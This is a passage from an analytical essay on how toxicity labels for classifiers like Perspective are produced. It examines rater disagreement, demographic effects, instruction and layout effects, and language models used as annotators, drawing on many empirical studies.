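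Perspectivism makes it harder to say when a rater has made a mistake, because it treats disagreement as legitimate. Röttger and colleagues point out that agreement statistics then measure, at best, how subjective the task is rather than how well raters did it. Asking the same rater twice would catch some slips, but not a misunderstanding that the rater holds both times.

Perspectivism is also hard to put into practice because it needs many raters for each text. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion about one text takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from the right population. Their estimate is consistent with the figures for the divided comment, where ten raters give a standard deviation of 0.15 and reducing it to 0.05 takes nearly a hundred. Their example of a study on that scale, by Sap and colleagues, collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but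 for only 15 texts.

Many perspectivists would also object to the pooled score itself, because it merges the perspectives they want to keep apart and weights each by its number of raters. They explain what such a score means without recommending its use.

A moderator who knows a group's judgement still has to decide whether to follow it. On a forum where most people regard any mention of gay couples as offensive, a classifier well trained on their ratings would give a gay couple's wedding announcement a high score. The score would accurately estimate what the forum's readers think. The moderator would need a separate argument, about fairness or the forum's purpose, to decide whether that opinion should count.

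### The application of a written rule

Toxicity could work like offside in football. People invented the offside rule, but a linesman can still get a decision wrong. If a company writes down what it counts as toxic, a rater can give an incorrect answer even though no comment is toxic independently of human decisions.

Röttger and colleagues build on this possibility by distinguishing descriptive annotation, which surveys what different raters believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks every rater to apply one belief set out in guidelines. Disagreement can be a finding in descriptive work, but in prescriptive work it shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the people running the project should fix the problem. They don't consider either approach superior, but they think dataset creators should choose one and say which.

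There are good reasons to choose the prescriptive approach. A platform has to treat similar posts alike, whoever reviews them. Facebook's moderators worked from guidelines that were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Users can also read a written rule and object to a particular clause, which they can't do with the unstated standards of several thousand anonymous raters.

To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. They asked the first group whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, and the second whether it met the criteria in detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.20 for personal feelings, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

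Perspective's raters had a definition and eight examples, which is closer to the short definition than to a full set of guidelines. The comparison is loose because the experiment was small and concerned hate speech, but the results suggest that people given a brief definition mostly rely on their own views. Labels collected that way belong to what Röttger and colleagues call "an undesirable middle ground", because they are neither a proper survey of opinion nor the result of applying a rule consistently.

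The rule-based account also changes what a middling score means. If a rule covered every case and all raters applied it perfectly, the rater share would be 0 or 1 for every comment. A share of 0.38 would then be a sign that the rule has a gap or that raters are misapplying it, not that 38% of people find the comment offensive.

Nobody can tell from labels like Perspective's whether annotators based their answers on rudeness or on the chance that someone would leave the discussion. *Let Guidelines Guide You* identifies this as a general weakness of annotation and proposes recording which guideline each annotator relied on for each text.

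Rair and colleagues go further and ask a separate yes-or-no question for each criterion. In their study of persuasive claims in commercial documents, a few criteria caused most of the instability. Developers could do the same for toxicity by asking separately whether a comment is rude and whether it would make someone leave a discussion. A split vote on one of those questions would show where raters disagree but, as Rair and colleagues acknowledge, not whether the wording was vague or the raters legitimately differed.

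Even carefully written rules, such as legal definitions of hate speech, leave room for interpretation, and raters fill the gaps with their own judgement. Agreement among raters also doesn't show that a rule is good. If a company told raters to mark every comment containing the word "gay" as toxic, they would agree almost perfectly. A classifier trained on their ratings and a guard model that takes the policy as input would both apply the rule, and gay users would be right to complain about both.

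### An indicator that needs outside evidence

Someone who objects to that rule must have an idea of toxicity that the rule fails to capture. Hartmann and colleagues describe how measurement theory in the social sciences deals with this kind of failure, drawing on Jacobs and Wallach (2021) and Wallach and colleagues (2025). Researchers start with a broad and often contested concept, such as toxicity. They define it explicitly as a construct, then build an instrument to measure it. Construct validity is the extent to which the instrument captures what its makers intended, and they must support any claim of validity with theory and evidence.

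The total score on a depression questionnaire, for example, accurately records which boxes a patient ticked. Whether it also measures depression depends on other evidence, such as whether high scores match clinicians' diagnoses and whether scores fall when patients recover.

Applied to toxicity, this separates whether the score predicts what raters would answer from whether those answers track the construct, two questions that developers often conflate. Testing a classifier on held-out labels addresses only the first. Hartmann and colleagues make a similar point about public benchmarks. Those that claim to measure toxicity usually derive from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data, so a good result shows fidelity to that scheme without validating the construct.

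Unlike the other accounts, this one easily allows for a mistake that all the raters share. If toxicity includes some effect on other people, every rater could be wrong about that effect. Dawid and Skene's method can't detect a shared mistake, because it looks exactly like perfect agreement. Perspectivism hardly allows for one when the question is about the raters' own reactions.

Jigsaw's public definition requires that a comment be "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The wording given to raters has varied. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version from Jigsaw's competition on Civil Comments in which the comment is likely to make "you" leave, whereas Perspective's main instructions refer to "a user". An answer about "a user" is a forecast that researchers can check against behaviour.

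### Whether toxic comments make people leave

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran the most direct test. In 2022, they recruited 742 people, mainly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began to hide posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.3 for a randomly chosen group of these users, without telling them. Most scores came from Detoxify. The hiding lasted six weeks, removed about 7% of what the group would have seen and cut the average toxicity score by 73%.

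When an extension hid toxic content, people spent 9% less time on Facebook and 7% less on YouTube, with no clear change on Twitter. The declines are the opposite of what we would expect if toxic content drove people away. People also looked at fewer comments on Facebook and Twitter, even when the researchers counted the hidden ones as seen. They spent almost two extra minutes a day on other social media, where the extension hid nothing. An overall index of engagement fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, a small effect that is less statistically significant when the errors are calculated more cautiously.

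A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests a reason. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. People found a profane post more entertaining than a similar clean one, but a hateful post less entertaining. Detoxify's makers acknowledge that swearing can raise its scores too much, so the extension may have hidden a lot of material that users enjoyed.

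The experiment doesn't quite test the definition, though, because closing Facebook is different from leaving a discussion. The definition given to raters also mentions giving up on sharing one's perspective, but the results on that were mostly null, with hiding toxic content having no clear effect on how often people posted or reacted. The participants also still used these platforms in 2022, so anyone whom toxic comments had already driven off couldn't take part.

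Observational work on whole conversations suggests the same thing. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) used Perspective to score about 500 million comments from eight platforms, going back to Usenet. As conversations went on, fewer people took part, but the proportion of toxic comments stayed roughly level. Participation also declined in almost the same way in toxic and non-toxic conversations. Avalle and colleagues conclude that people may leave regardless of toxicity, and note that this challenges part of Perspective's definition of toxicity. These averages could still conceal some people leaving because of an insult while others are drawn in by the argument.

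Other field studies fit the idea that some users are drawn to toxic discussions. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* found that active users commented more in more toxic communities. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users in a large experiment shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall, especially if they were more toxic to begin with. But users who stay longer don't necessarily enjoy the platform more. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed designed to show fewer toxic posts and more constructive dialogue reduced exposure to toxicity, while people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

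The results are very different for people who receive toxic comments. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments left on editors' personal talk pages in six languages. They matched editors who had received a toxic comment with equally active editors who had received an ordinary one, and compared their activity over the 100 days before and after. On the English Wikipedia, recipients of toxic comments lost 1.2 more active days than their matches. The difference ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian edition to 1.9 on the French. Recipients were also more likely to quit, however many edits they had made before.

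This study is observational. Editors who receive abuse may have been in disputes that would have discouraged them anyway, and matching on activity doesn't rule that out. Still, the effect appears in all six languages and is larger for comments with higher toxicity scores, as one would expect if the comments themselves were responsible.

The most plausible reading is that the same insult can drive away its target and keep onlookers scrolling. Hartmann and colleagues, who cite the browser experiment, conclude that Perspective's definition wrongly treats an effect that depends on the reader as a property of the text. The evidence supports this conclusion only for the "leave" clause. It does not address whether a comment is rude, which was enough to make it toxic under the raters' instructions. It also does not count against the claim that the score estimates the raters' judgement, since a classifier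 can correctly predict the raters' answers even when the raters are wrong about whether people will leave.

### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when a developer hires other raters or rewrites the instructions.

| Account | Different raters, same instructions | Same raters, different instructions |
|---|---|---|
| True label | Equally careful raters give the same labels, apart from random errors | Clearer instructions reduce errors, but the same comments remain toxic |
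| Judgement of a group | Labels change wherever the new group judges differently | Labels change if the new question calls for a different judgement, and groups may still differ |
| Written rule | Labels change little if the rule is detailed and the raters know it, and more where it leaves gaps | Labels change on the comments that the two rules treat differently |
| Indicator of a construct | Labels may change, and outside evidence shows which raters track the construct better | Labels may change, and outside evidence shows which wording tracks the construct better |

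A difference between two groups of raters does not rule out a true label, since one group may have been hurried or unfamiliar with the slang. The true-label account becomes hard to defend if the groups still differ when both have enough time and context and understand the language equally well. If they gave the same answers under those conditions, the choice of raters would hardly matter, even if perspectivists were right about what toxicity is.

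## Experiments that change who the raters are

Researchers can test whether the choice of raters matters by giving different people the same texts and instructions. Goyal and colleagues had 25,500 Civil Comments re-rated to test this. They chose a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans, a third for mentioning LGBTQ people, and a third for mentioning neither. An outside company formed one pool of American raters who identified as African American, one who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which gave 382,500 ratings.

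Over the whole collection, the pools barely differed. The odds that a control rater would call a comment toxic were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ rater. At that ratio, if 38% of LGBTQ raters called a comment toxic, about 37% of control raters would too. The ratio between control and African American raters was 0.986, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. The pools differed more on some narrower questions. Control raters' odds of seeing a threat were 0.714 times those of African American raters, but their odds of seeing an insult were slightly higher (1.066 times).

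Even the 0.957 needs some caution. The regression behind it had only three parameters for pools, raters and comments, so it can't have estimated a separate baseline for each rater. A few strict raters who rated thousands of comments could produce a difference that small. On the other hand, the raters in all three pools had passed the same screening test on what counts as toxic, which probably made the pools more alike than the groups they came from.

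The pools' ratings differed far more on individual comments. On a scale from −2 ("Very toxic") to 1 ("Not toxic"), the African American pool's average was at least one point away from the control pool's on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's average was that far away on 12.5%. The gaps went in both directions. Four of the five control raters called the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another commenter wrote that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and his victims white. All five African American raters found this comment toxic, and no control rater did.

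### How often five raters would differ by chance

Five ratings are a small sample, so two pools with the same opinions would sometimes differ by a point. How often this happens depends on how much people disagree about the comment. The table gives the chance of a one-point gap between two sets of five raters drawn from the same population, for three invented comments.

| Answers in the shared population | Chance of a gap of one point or more |
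|---|---|
| 90% "Not toxic", 10% "Toxic" | 1% |
| 75% "Not toxic", 10% "Unsure", 10% "Toxic", 5% "Very toxic" | 10% |
| 50% "Not toxic", 10% "Unsure", 20% "Toxic", 20% "Very toxic" | 25% |

If every comment were like the one in the middle row, 10% of them would show one-point gaps even with no difference between the pools. Chance could therefore account for much of the 12%, perhaps most of it. The two specialised pools also have almost the same figure, as sampling noise would tend to produce, but the figures would be somewhat alike anyway because both comparisons use the same control ratings.

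The most extreme splits are harder to attribute to chance. If opinion on a comment is evenly divided, the chance that two pools of five raters will each be unanimous and disagree with each other is only 1 in 512. But a search through thousands of comments will turn up a few such cases, and Goyal and colleagues took their examples from the hundred or so comments with the largest gaps, choosing ones whose themes matched the raters' identities. The examples show what a group difference might look like, but not how common it is.

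Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with a one-point gap mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those where the pools' averages were identical. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because identical averages are most likely when all ten raters say "Not toxic", so the comparison is partly between controversial comments and bland ones. A comment about race or sexuality may divide raters within each pool as much as it divides one pool from the other.

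A better test would shuffle the raters among the pools at random, keeping each person's answers together, and count the one-point gaps again. Repeating this many times would show how many gaps to expect by chance. Goyal and colleagues don't report such a baseline, but they have released the individual ratings, so anyone could calculate it.

### Comparing groups with themselves

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of shuffling to two other datasets. They measured how well members of a group agree with one another and with everyone else. Both measures are 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. They then divided the first measure by the second. A ratio of 1 means that knowing the group doesn't help to predict who will agree with whom.

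For *DICES Dataset*, a study of chatbot safety, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups. They removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104 who had all judged the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unacceptable reply. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" meant that the rater considered the conversation unsafe.

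The other dataset, D3, is closer to toxicity. It contains about 4,500 comments, taken from Jigsaw's datasets, which 4,309 people in eight world regions rated for offensiveness. Here are some of the results for both:

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES: Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| DICES: White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
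| DICES: White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| DICES: Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| D3: North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| D3: Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| D3: Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |

In DICES, no age or gender group had a significant ratio by itself, and Latine raters were the only racial group with one. Combining race and gender revealed more differences. White men agreed with each other more than with outsiders, largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, while White women and Asian women each agreed more with raters outside their own group than with those in it. Only the ratio for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Region mattered more consistently in D3, where six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1.

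The ratios can make regional differences seem larger than they are, though. Agreement was very low both between two North Americans (0.143) and between a North American and someone from another region (0.110). Moving from a worldwide pool to a North American one would remove only a little of the disagreement, because North Americans disagree with each other almost as much as they do with people from other regions.

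Ratings can also differ greatly between groups for one text and hardly at all overall. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give the example of a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user gets back. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Groups of that size would differ this much by chance about one time in fifty, which could produce roughly seven such gaps among 350 conversations. But because this conversation is about lynching, a real difference is much more plausible than chance.

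### Raters' beliefs and experiences

Race and gender may be poor stand-ins for whatever makes people judge differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) also asked raters about their beliefs, including their politics, their views on free speech and their agreement with racist statements. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated about 600 posts, with six ratings for each. The posts included anti-Black language, vulgar language and African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

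More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Replacing liberal raters with conservative ones would therefore lower the toxicity labels on anti-Black posts and raise them on posts in African American English. The average label might not change if the collection had enough of both.

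These are correlations, and raters' beliefs also correlate with age, education, region and much else. But differences in strictness or carelessness alone would not easily explain the pattern, since a strict rater should give higher ratings to both kinds of post.

Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study. According to Homan and colleagues, 17,280 people rated posts from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, with five ratings per post. LGBTQ raters were more likely to call a post toxic, and Goyal and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. People who often saw others being targeted were less likely to call a post toxic, perhaps because they had become used to seeing it.

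Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out in *Who and What?* that much of this research does not account for differences in strictness between individual raters or in severity between posts. The regression by Kumar and colleagues is one example. If a few unusually strict people happen to belong to one group, and each rates many posts, such a model can wrongly attribute their personal habits to the group.

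### What a group adds once individuals are in the model

The results look quite different when researchers give every rater and every text its own baseline. Homan and colleagues did this with 252 raters in the United States and India and 1,340 chatbot conversations, including the 350 above. These baselines alone accounted for 58.8% of the variation in the ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to only 60.4%.

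The 1.6% figure understates how much of the variation demographics explain. If the members of a group are all a little stricter than average, their individual baselines already include that strictness, so adding the group to the model explains nothing more. Without the individual baselines, the added variables account for about 28% of the variation. That figure overstates the contribution of demographics because it includes the phase of data collection, which showed the largest differences and involved different conversations. The true contribution must be somewhere between the two figures, but the published figures aren't enough to determine where.

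Maurer and colleagues ran a stricter test on four datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. Their models gave each rater and each text its own baseline, included up to 19 rater characteristics and more than 300 text features, and shrank weak effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, one of offensive Reddit comments and one of hate speech, no general effect of any rater characteristic remained. An earlier analysis of the Reddit data had found such effects. Maurer and colleagues suspect that they disappeared because the new model accounted for differences between individuals.

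Effects that combined a certain kind of rater with a certain kind of text survived more often. In the Reddit data, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In data from several world regions, women appeared to give higher ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution. In the hate-speech data, the effect of age depended on the rater's politics: older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. An analysis that looked only for an overall effect of age would have missed this because the two trends run in opposite directions.

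Maurer and colleagues also checked whether such effects would recur with new people. They split the raters from the multi-region dataset into two equal groups with similar demographics. Both groups had rated the same comments under the same instructions, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. The only general characteristic with an effect in both groups was how much importance raters attached to protecting vulnerable people from harm. Two pools can therefore match a population on age, gender and country and still show different patterns of judgement.

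In samples from Kumar and colleagues' data, the strongest predictors were whether a rater was comfortable seeing the comment and whether the rater thought a website should remove it. This isn't much of an explanation, because someone who wants a comment removed has more or less said that it is toxic.

Studies disagree about whether raters' demographic details help a program predict ratings. Maurer and colleagues list three studies in which the details helped and two, including one by Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), that found no convincing evidence that they did. The negative results make sense if most disagreement is between people of the same age, gender and background. They are evidence against using a person's demographic group to summarize their opinions, but they don't show that raters are interchangeable, since individuals in these datasets differ a great deal.

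### When a difference between groups changes the score

People often conflate three claims: that raters differ, that they differ by group, and that the group differences change the pooled label. The evidence for individual differences is overwhelming. Group differences are real but mostly small, and they are concentrated in particular combinations of raters and texts. Whether they change the pooled label also depends on how many raters from each group are in the pool.

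Suppose every LGBTQ rater would call a certain comment toxic and no other rater would. Goyal and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.5% of the American population is LGBTQ. In a pool that mirrored the population, 4.5% of raters would call the comment toxic, so a classifier trained on their ratings would treat it as harmless. If half the pool were LGBTQ, the figure would be 50%. Even the largest possible disagreement between groups therefore barely affects the score unless the developers make the minority's share of the pool far larger than its share of the population.

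The lynching conversation is less extreme. Goyal and colleagues use 13.4% as the African American share of the population. In a pool of only Black and White raters with that share of Black members, about 41% would call the conversation unsafe. With equal numbers of Black and White raters, 53% would. A site with a 50% threshold would change its decision because of recruitment alone, as with the invented 80/20 comment.

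Gaps like these can coexist with a tiny average difference because they are uncommon and partly cancel out. If group B's share were 40 percentage points higher than group A's on ten of 100 comments, 40 points lower on nine, and the same on the other 81, the average difference would be only 0.4 points, even though the groups were far apart on 19 comments. The examples from Goyal and colleagues suggest how opposite gaps can arise. African American raters objected to an insinuation about a black killer that the control raters let pass. The control raters also objected to some sarcastic comments attacking racism, but African American raters found those comments acceptable.

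For most comments, then, an American developer could replace one pool of English-speaking American raters with another and expect nearly the same score. Groups have little to disagree about in a plain insult such as "haha you guys are a bunch of losers". The pool matters most for comments that insinuate something about a group, use a slur or a minority dialect, or mention an identity to defend it. Zhang and Çöltekin found that the text alone poorly predicts how much raters will disagree, so developers can't simply pick these comments out in advance.

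Models trained on different pools' ratings also reproduce some of the differences between the pools. Goyal and colleagues trained one model on each pool's ratings and looked for the comments the models scored most differently. One came from a supporter of LGBTQ rights who objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The model trained on control ratings scored it 0.52 and the model trained on LGBTQ ratings scored it 0.115, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it only under the first model. Some of this gap could be noise, because these were the most extreme cases and two models trained on separate samples from a single pool would also disagree on some comments.

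The biggest shift in any of these studies came from replacing ordinary raters with professionals. In DICES, Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority label with the label of a trust-and-safety expert, which five other experts had checked. The two labels disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The expertuniquely rated 30% of the conversations unsafe, and the crowd uniquely rated 4% unsafe. But the experts belonged to the team that writes the guidelines for raters and oversees safety evaluations, so they probably differed from the crowd in their knowledge of the rules as well as in who they were.

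## Experiments that change what the raters are asked

To separate the effect of the task from the effect of who the raters are, researchers have to recruit everyone from one source, keep the texts the same and change only what they ask.

### Asking about features or about a rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two ways of asking that should be equivalent. They wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which violated it. A comment violated the forum's guidelines if it was threatening, used obscene language, or was negative about a sensitive characteristic such as race or religion.

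The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code, taking the comments from Civil Comments. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for small online tasks, then labelled them in separate groups. One group never saw the code and only said whether each feature was present. If a worker answered yes to any feature, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each group, which gave 40,000 judgements per group for each code. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the two conditions "descriptive" and "normative", which is a different distinction from Röttger and colleagues' descriptive and prescriptive annotation.)

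The feature questions produced more violations under all four codes, by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. If we ignore the direction of each difference, the two groups were about 10 points apart on a typical outfit or comment and 20 points apart on a typical meal or dog.

The 10-point figure for comments is weak evidence by itself. If 20% of people would call a comment a violation under either question, two sets of 20 raters would differ by about 10 points on average by chance. The stronger evidence is that the differences are mostly in the same direction under four codes, with raters recruited separately for each.

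The results for individual comments are weaker still. Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately and found a significant difference for 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments, which is within the 5% that a test at the 5% level can flag when nothing has changed. The test would also miss most real shifts of this size, because with 20 answers on each side, a comment near the middle of the scale needs a gap of roughly 30 points to count as significant. The experiment therefore supports a modest shift across comments in general but doesn't show which comments shifted.

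The researchers didn't assign workers to groups strictly at random either. They released batches of work for one condition after another and barred anyone who had done one condition from the others. All the feature labels for comments came from only 268 people, and all the rule labels came from 258, so a few strict and very active workers could account for some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain why it has the same direction under every code.

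Part of the excess may come from combining answers, since someone who wrongly says yes to 5% of feature questions has about a 14% chance of at least one wrong yes in three. But for 11 of the 12 features, people also reported the feature itself more often when they hadn't seen a code. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone, but they didn't test this explanation.

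To test whether the people who saw the code simply had more context, a third group answered the feature questions after learning what the answers were for. Those rating comments were told the purpose was to identify "respectful" text. The gap remained under all four codes. The share of comments with a significant difference from the rule judgements rose from about 4% to 10%.

The difference carried over to trained models. When the researchers tested models on new items with rule labels, the ones trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. For comments, switching to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, although the results for comments varied a lot between training runs. A model trained on feature labels may still predict those labels well, but they differ from judgments about whether a comment breaks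 the forum's rules.

Balagopalan and colleagues name Perspective as an example of this practice. A forum that removes every comment scoring above 0.8 applies the rule "if toxic, then remove" to raters' answers about whether comments are toxic. If the pattern in this experiment holds on such a forum, people asked directly whether each comment should come down would remove fewer.

### Changing only the screens

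Even the layout of a task can change the answers. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for studies, and randomly assigned them to five versions of one task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets for both. The versions differed only in how they arranged the two questions. In each version, three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

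| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

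The biggest gap between versions is about 7 points for each label. The version with the highest rate of hate speech labels has the second-lowest rate of offensive language labels, so the gaps don't reflect a general change in strictness. Some people who saw both questions on one screen may have ticked one box and moved on, while people who went through their tweets a second time may have been tired. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

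The smaller gaps are less certain. Kern and colleagues report that swapping the order of the two screens had a significant effect on hate-speech labels, but the 1.4-point gap is only about two standard errors. Even that calculation treats all 9,000 answers in each version as independent, although each person gave about 50 of them. An earlier study they cite, by Beck and colleagues, found a much larger effect in the same direction, with 46.6% of tweets labeled as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

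Kern and colleagues then trained a model on the labels from each version and tested each model on the labels from every version. No model had an advantage on its own version's test labels, although each should have had one if it had learned a distinct idea of hate speech from its training labels. The choice of test labels often affected performance more than the choice of training labels.

This result counts against the idea that layout changes which tweets a model scores as most offensive. It is weaker evidence about whether layout changes how high the scores are. One of Kern and colleagues' two measures depends only on how a model orders the tweets, and the other on yes-or-no decisions, so a model could give every tweet a slightly higher score without doing much worse on either. A well-calibrated model trained on the single-screen labels should give these tweets an average offensiveness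 score of about 0.52, and one trained on the last version in the table about 0.59. A researcher who uses the scores to estimate how much offensive language a website contains would get different estimates from the two models.

### Showing raters the previous comment

Civil Comments raters judged each comment without seeing what it replied to, so several teams have tried adding the missing context. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), the same group of annotators labelled tweets first without context and then, three months later, with up to five previous tweets. The pooled label changed for 12% of the tweets. Some of these changes were ordinary inconsistency, since the researchers found cases where annotators had made a mistake in one round or had chosen arbitrarily both times.

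Showing raters the conversational context doesn't shift their labels in a consistent direction across studies. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) relabelled 10,000 Civil Comments posts with the parent post visible, and raters judged fewer of them toxic. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) used separate sets of 10,000 comments, and raters labelled 0.6% toxic without context and 1.5% with it. A reply can look worse or better once the reader knows what provoked it, so no uniform correction would make the scores of a classifier trained on isolated comments fit readers who see the whole thread.

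### Language models as annotators

Many developers now get labels from a language model instead of a crowd. A model doesn't get tired, and using one model with fixed settings might seem to remove the variation between raters. In September 2026, Reiter, Kern and colleagues tested this in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, using the same 3,000 tweets. They gave seven models the same definitions in twelve task designs. The designs varied in whether the model answered the two questions together or separately (and in which order), whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to give its confidence. They ran every combination of model and design three times, which produced about 756,000 labels for each question.

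Repeated runs of the same model and design had a median agreement beyond chance of 0.91. When only the design changed, agreement fell to 0.76. The drop is probably not just noise, because Reiter and colleagues compared designs using each model's most common answer over three runs, which should have raised agreement between designs. Agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.54.

A model's labels can be highly repeatable and still depend heavily on the design, because repeating a run only tests whether the model answers the same prompt in the same way. If a model calls a tweet hate speech with probability 0.97 under one design and 0.05 under another, two runs of the same design will agree more than 90% of the time, but runs of different designs will disagree about 92% of the time.

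Design choices that look like technical details changed the labels. Showing six tweets at a time, which cut costs by about 76%, lowered the share of tweets labelled as offensive language by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. A developer could not simply correct for these effects, because showing tweets in batches raised the hate-speech rate for three models and lowered it for four. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

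Ordinary error bars don't include this variation. With 3,000 tweets, random sampling alone makes the rate of offensive language uncertain by about ±1.5 points. Reiter and colleagues estimate ±12.8 points when they also include the choice of design and model. Labelling more tweets would reduce only the sampling part. The models' confidence didn't solve the problem either, partly because it also depended on the design. For offensive language, it dropped by 6.6 points when the same tweets came in batches.

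Reiter and colleagues also compared the models with the people in the five-version experiment. Across the designs that didn't ask for confidence, the models' label rates varied 1.4 times as much as the human rates for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. The comparison is rough because the human and model designs weren't identical. But asking both questions together lowered the human rate of offensive language by 6.0 points and raised the models' rate by 2.7 points, so a developer can't assume that a model will react to a design the way people do.

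*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) used newer models and is more reassuring about averages. It tested 120 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale on 521 sentences, each of which 15 people had rated from 1 to 7 for toxicity. On average, a combination's mean rating was only 0.16 points away from the human mean. Changing the scale alone could shift the mean by up to 0.93 points, but a scale from −3 to 3 caused most of that shift, probably because the models treated zero as "neutral". Errors on individual sentences were larger, typically more than half a point for 83% of the combinations. The sentences were probably easier to rate than real tweets, since another language model had written them to cover a range of toxicity.

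In the same study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted Perspective's 0-to-1 scores to the 1-to-7 scale and found them 0.82 points lower than people's ratings. But those people had rated severity, which Perspective's score doesn't reflect, so the gap doesn't show that Perspective predicted its own raters' judgments inaccurately.

### Whether better instructions solve the problem

One could object that these experiments only show the effects of a badly designed task, and that with a precise definition, good examples and proper training, raters would stop guessing and the score would measure toxicity itself.

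Better instructions can reduce disagreement. Detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, and longer prompts brought the models' toxicity ratings closer to human ones in the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff. But instructions often do this by deciding cases that raters would otherwise decide for themselves, and whoever wrote the instructions could have decided those cases differently.

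*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that its raters found it unclear whether to count satire, rudeness towards a hateful group such as Nazis, or toxic text quoted in order to disagree with it. Suppose a comment quotes a slur to condemn it, and 45% of raters call the comment toxic under vague instructions. Under a new guideline that counts slurs as toxic even in quotation, the share rises to 95%. Under a different guideline that exempts quotations criticising the slur, it falls to 5%. Both guidelines cut the disagreement term q(1 − q) from about 0.25 to about 0.05, but a classifier trained on ratings made under the first would score the comment 0.95, while one trained on ratings made under the second would score it 0.05.

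Real instructions involve such decisions too. Kern and colleagues gave their raters a tutorial that includes a tweet calling for a boycott over the racist name of an American football team. They told raters to label the tweet as offensive language, because it contains the name, but not as hate speech, because its author opposes racism. Another researcher could reasonably have chosen neither label.

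Some improvements do only remove errors. Suppose that raters press the wrong button with probability e, which is below one half and the same for both answers. If their intended share is q, the observed share is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(q − ½)

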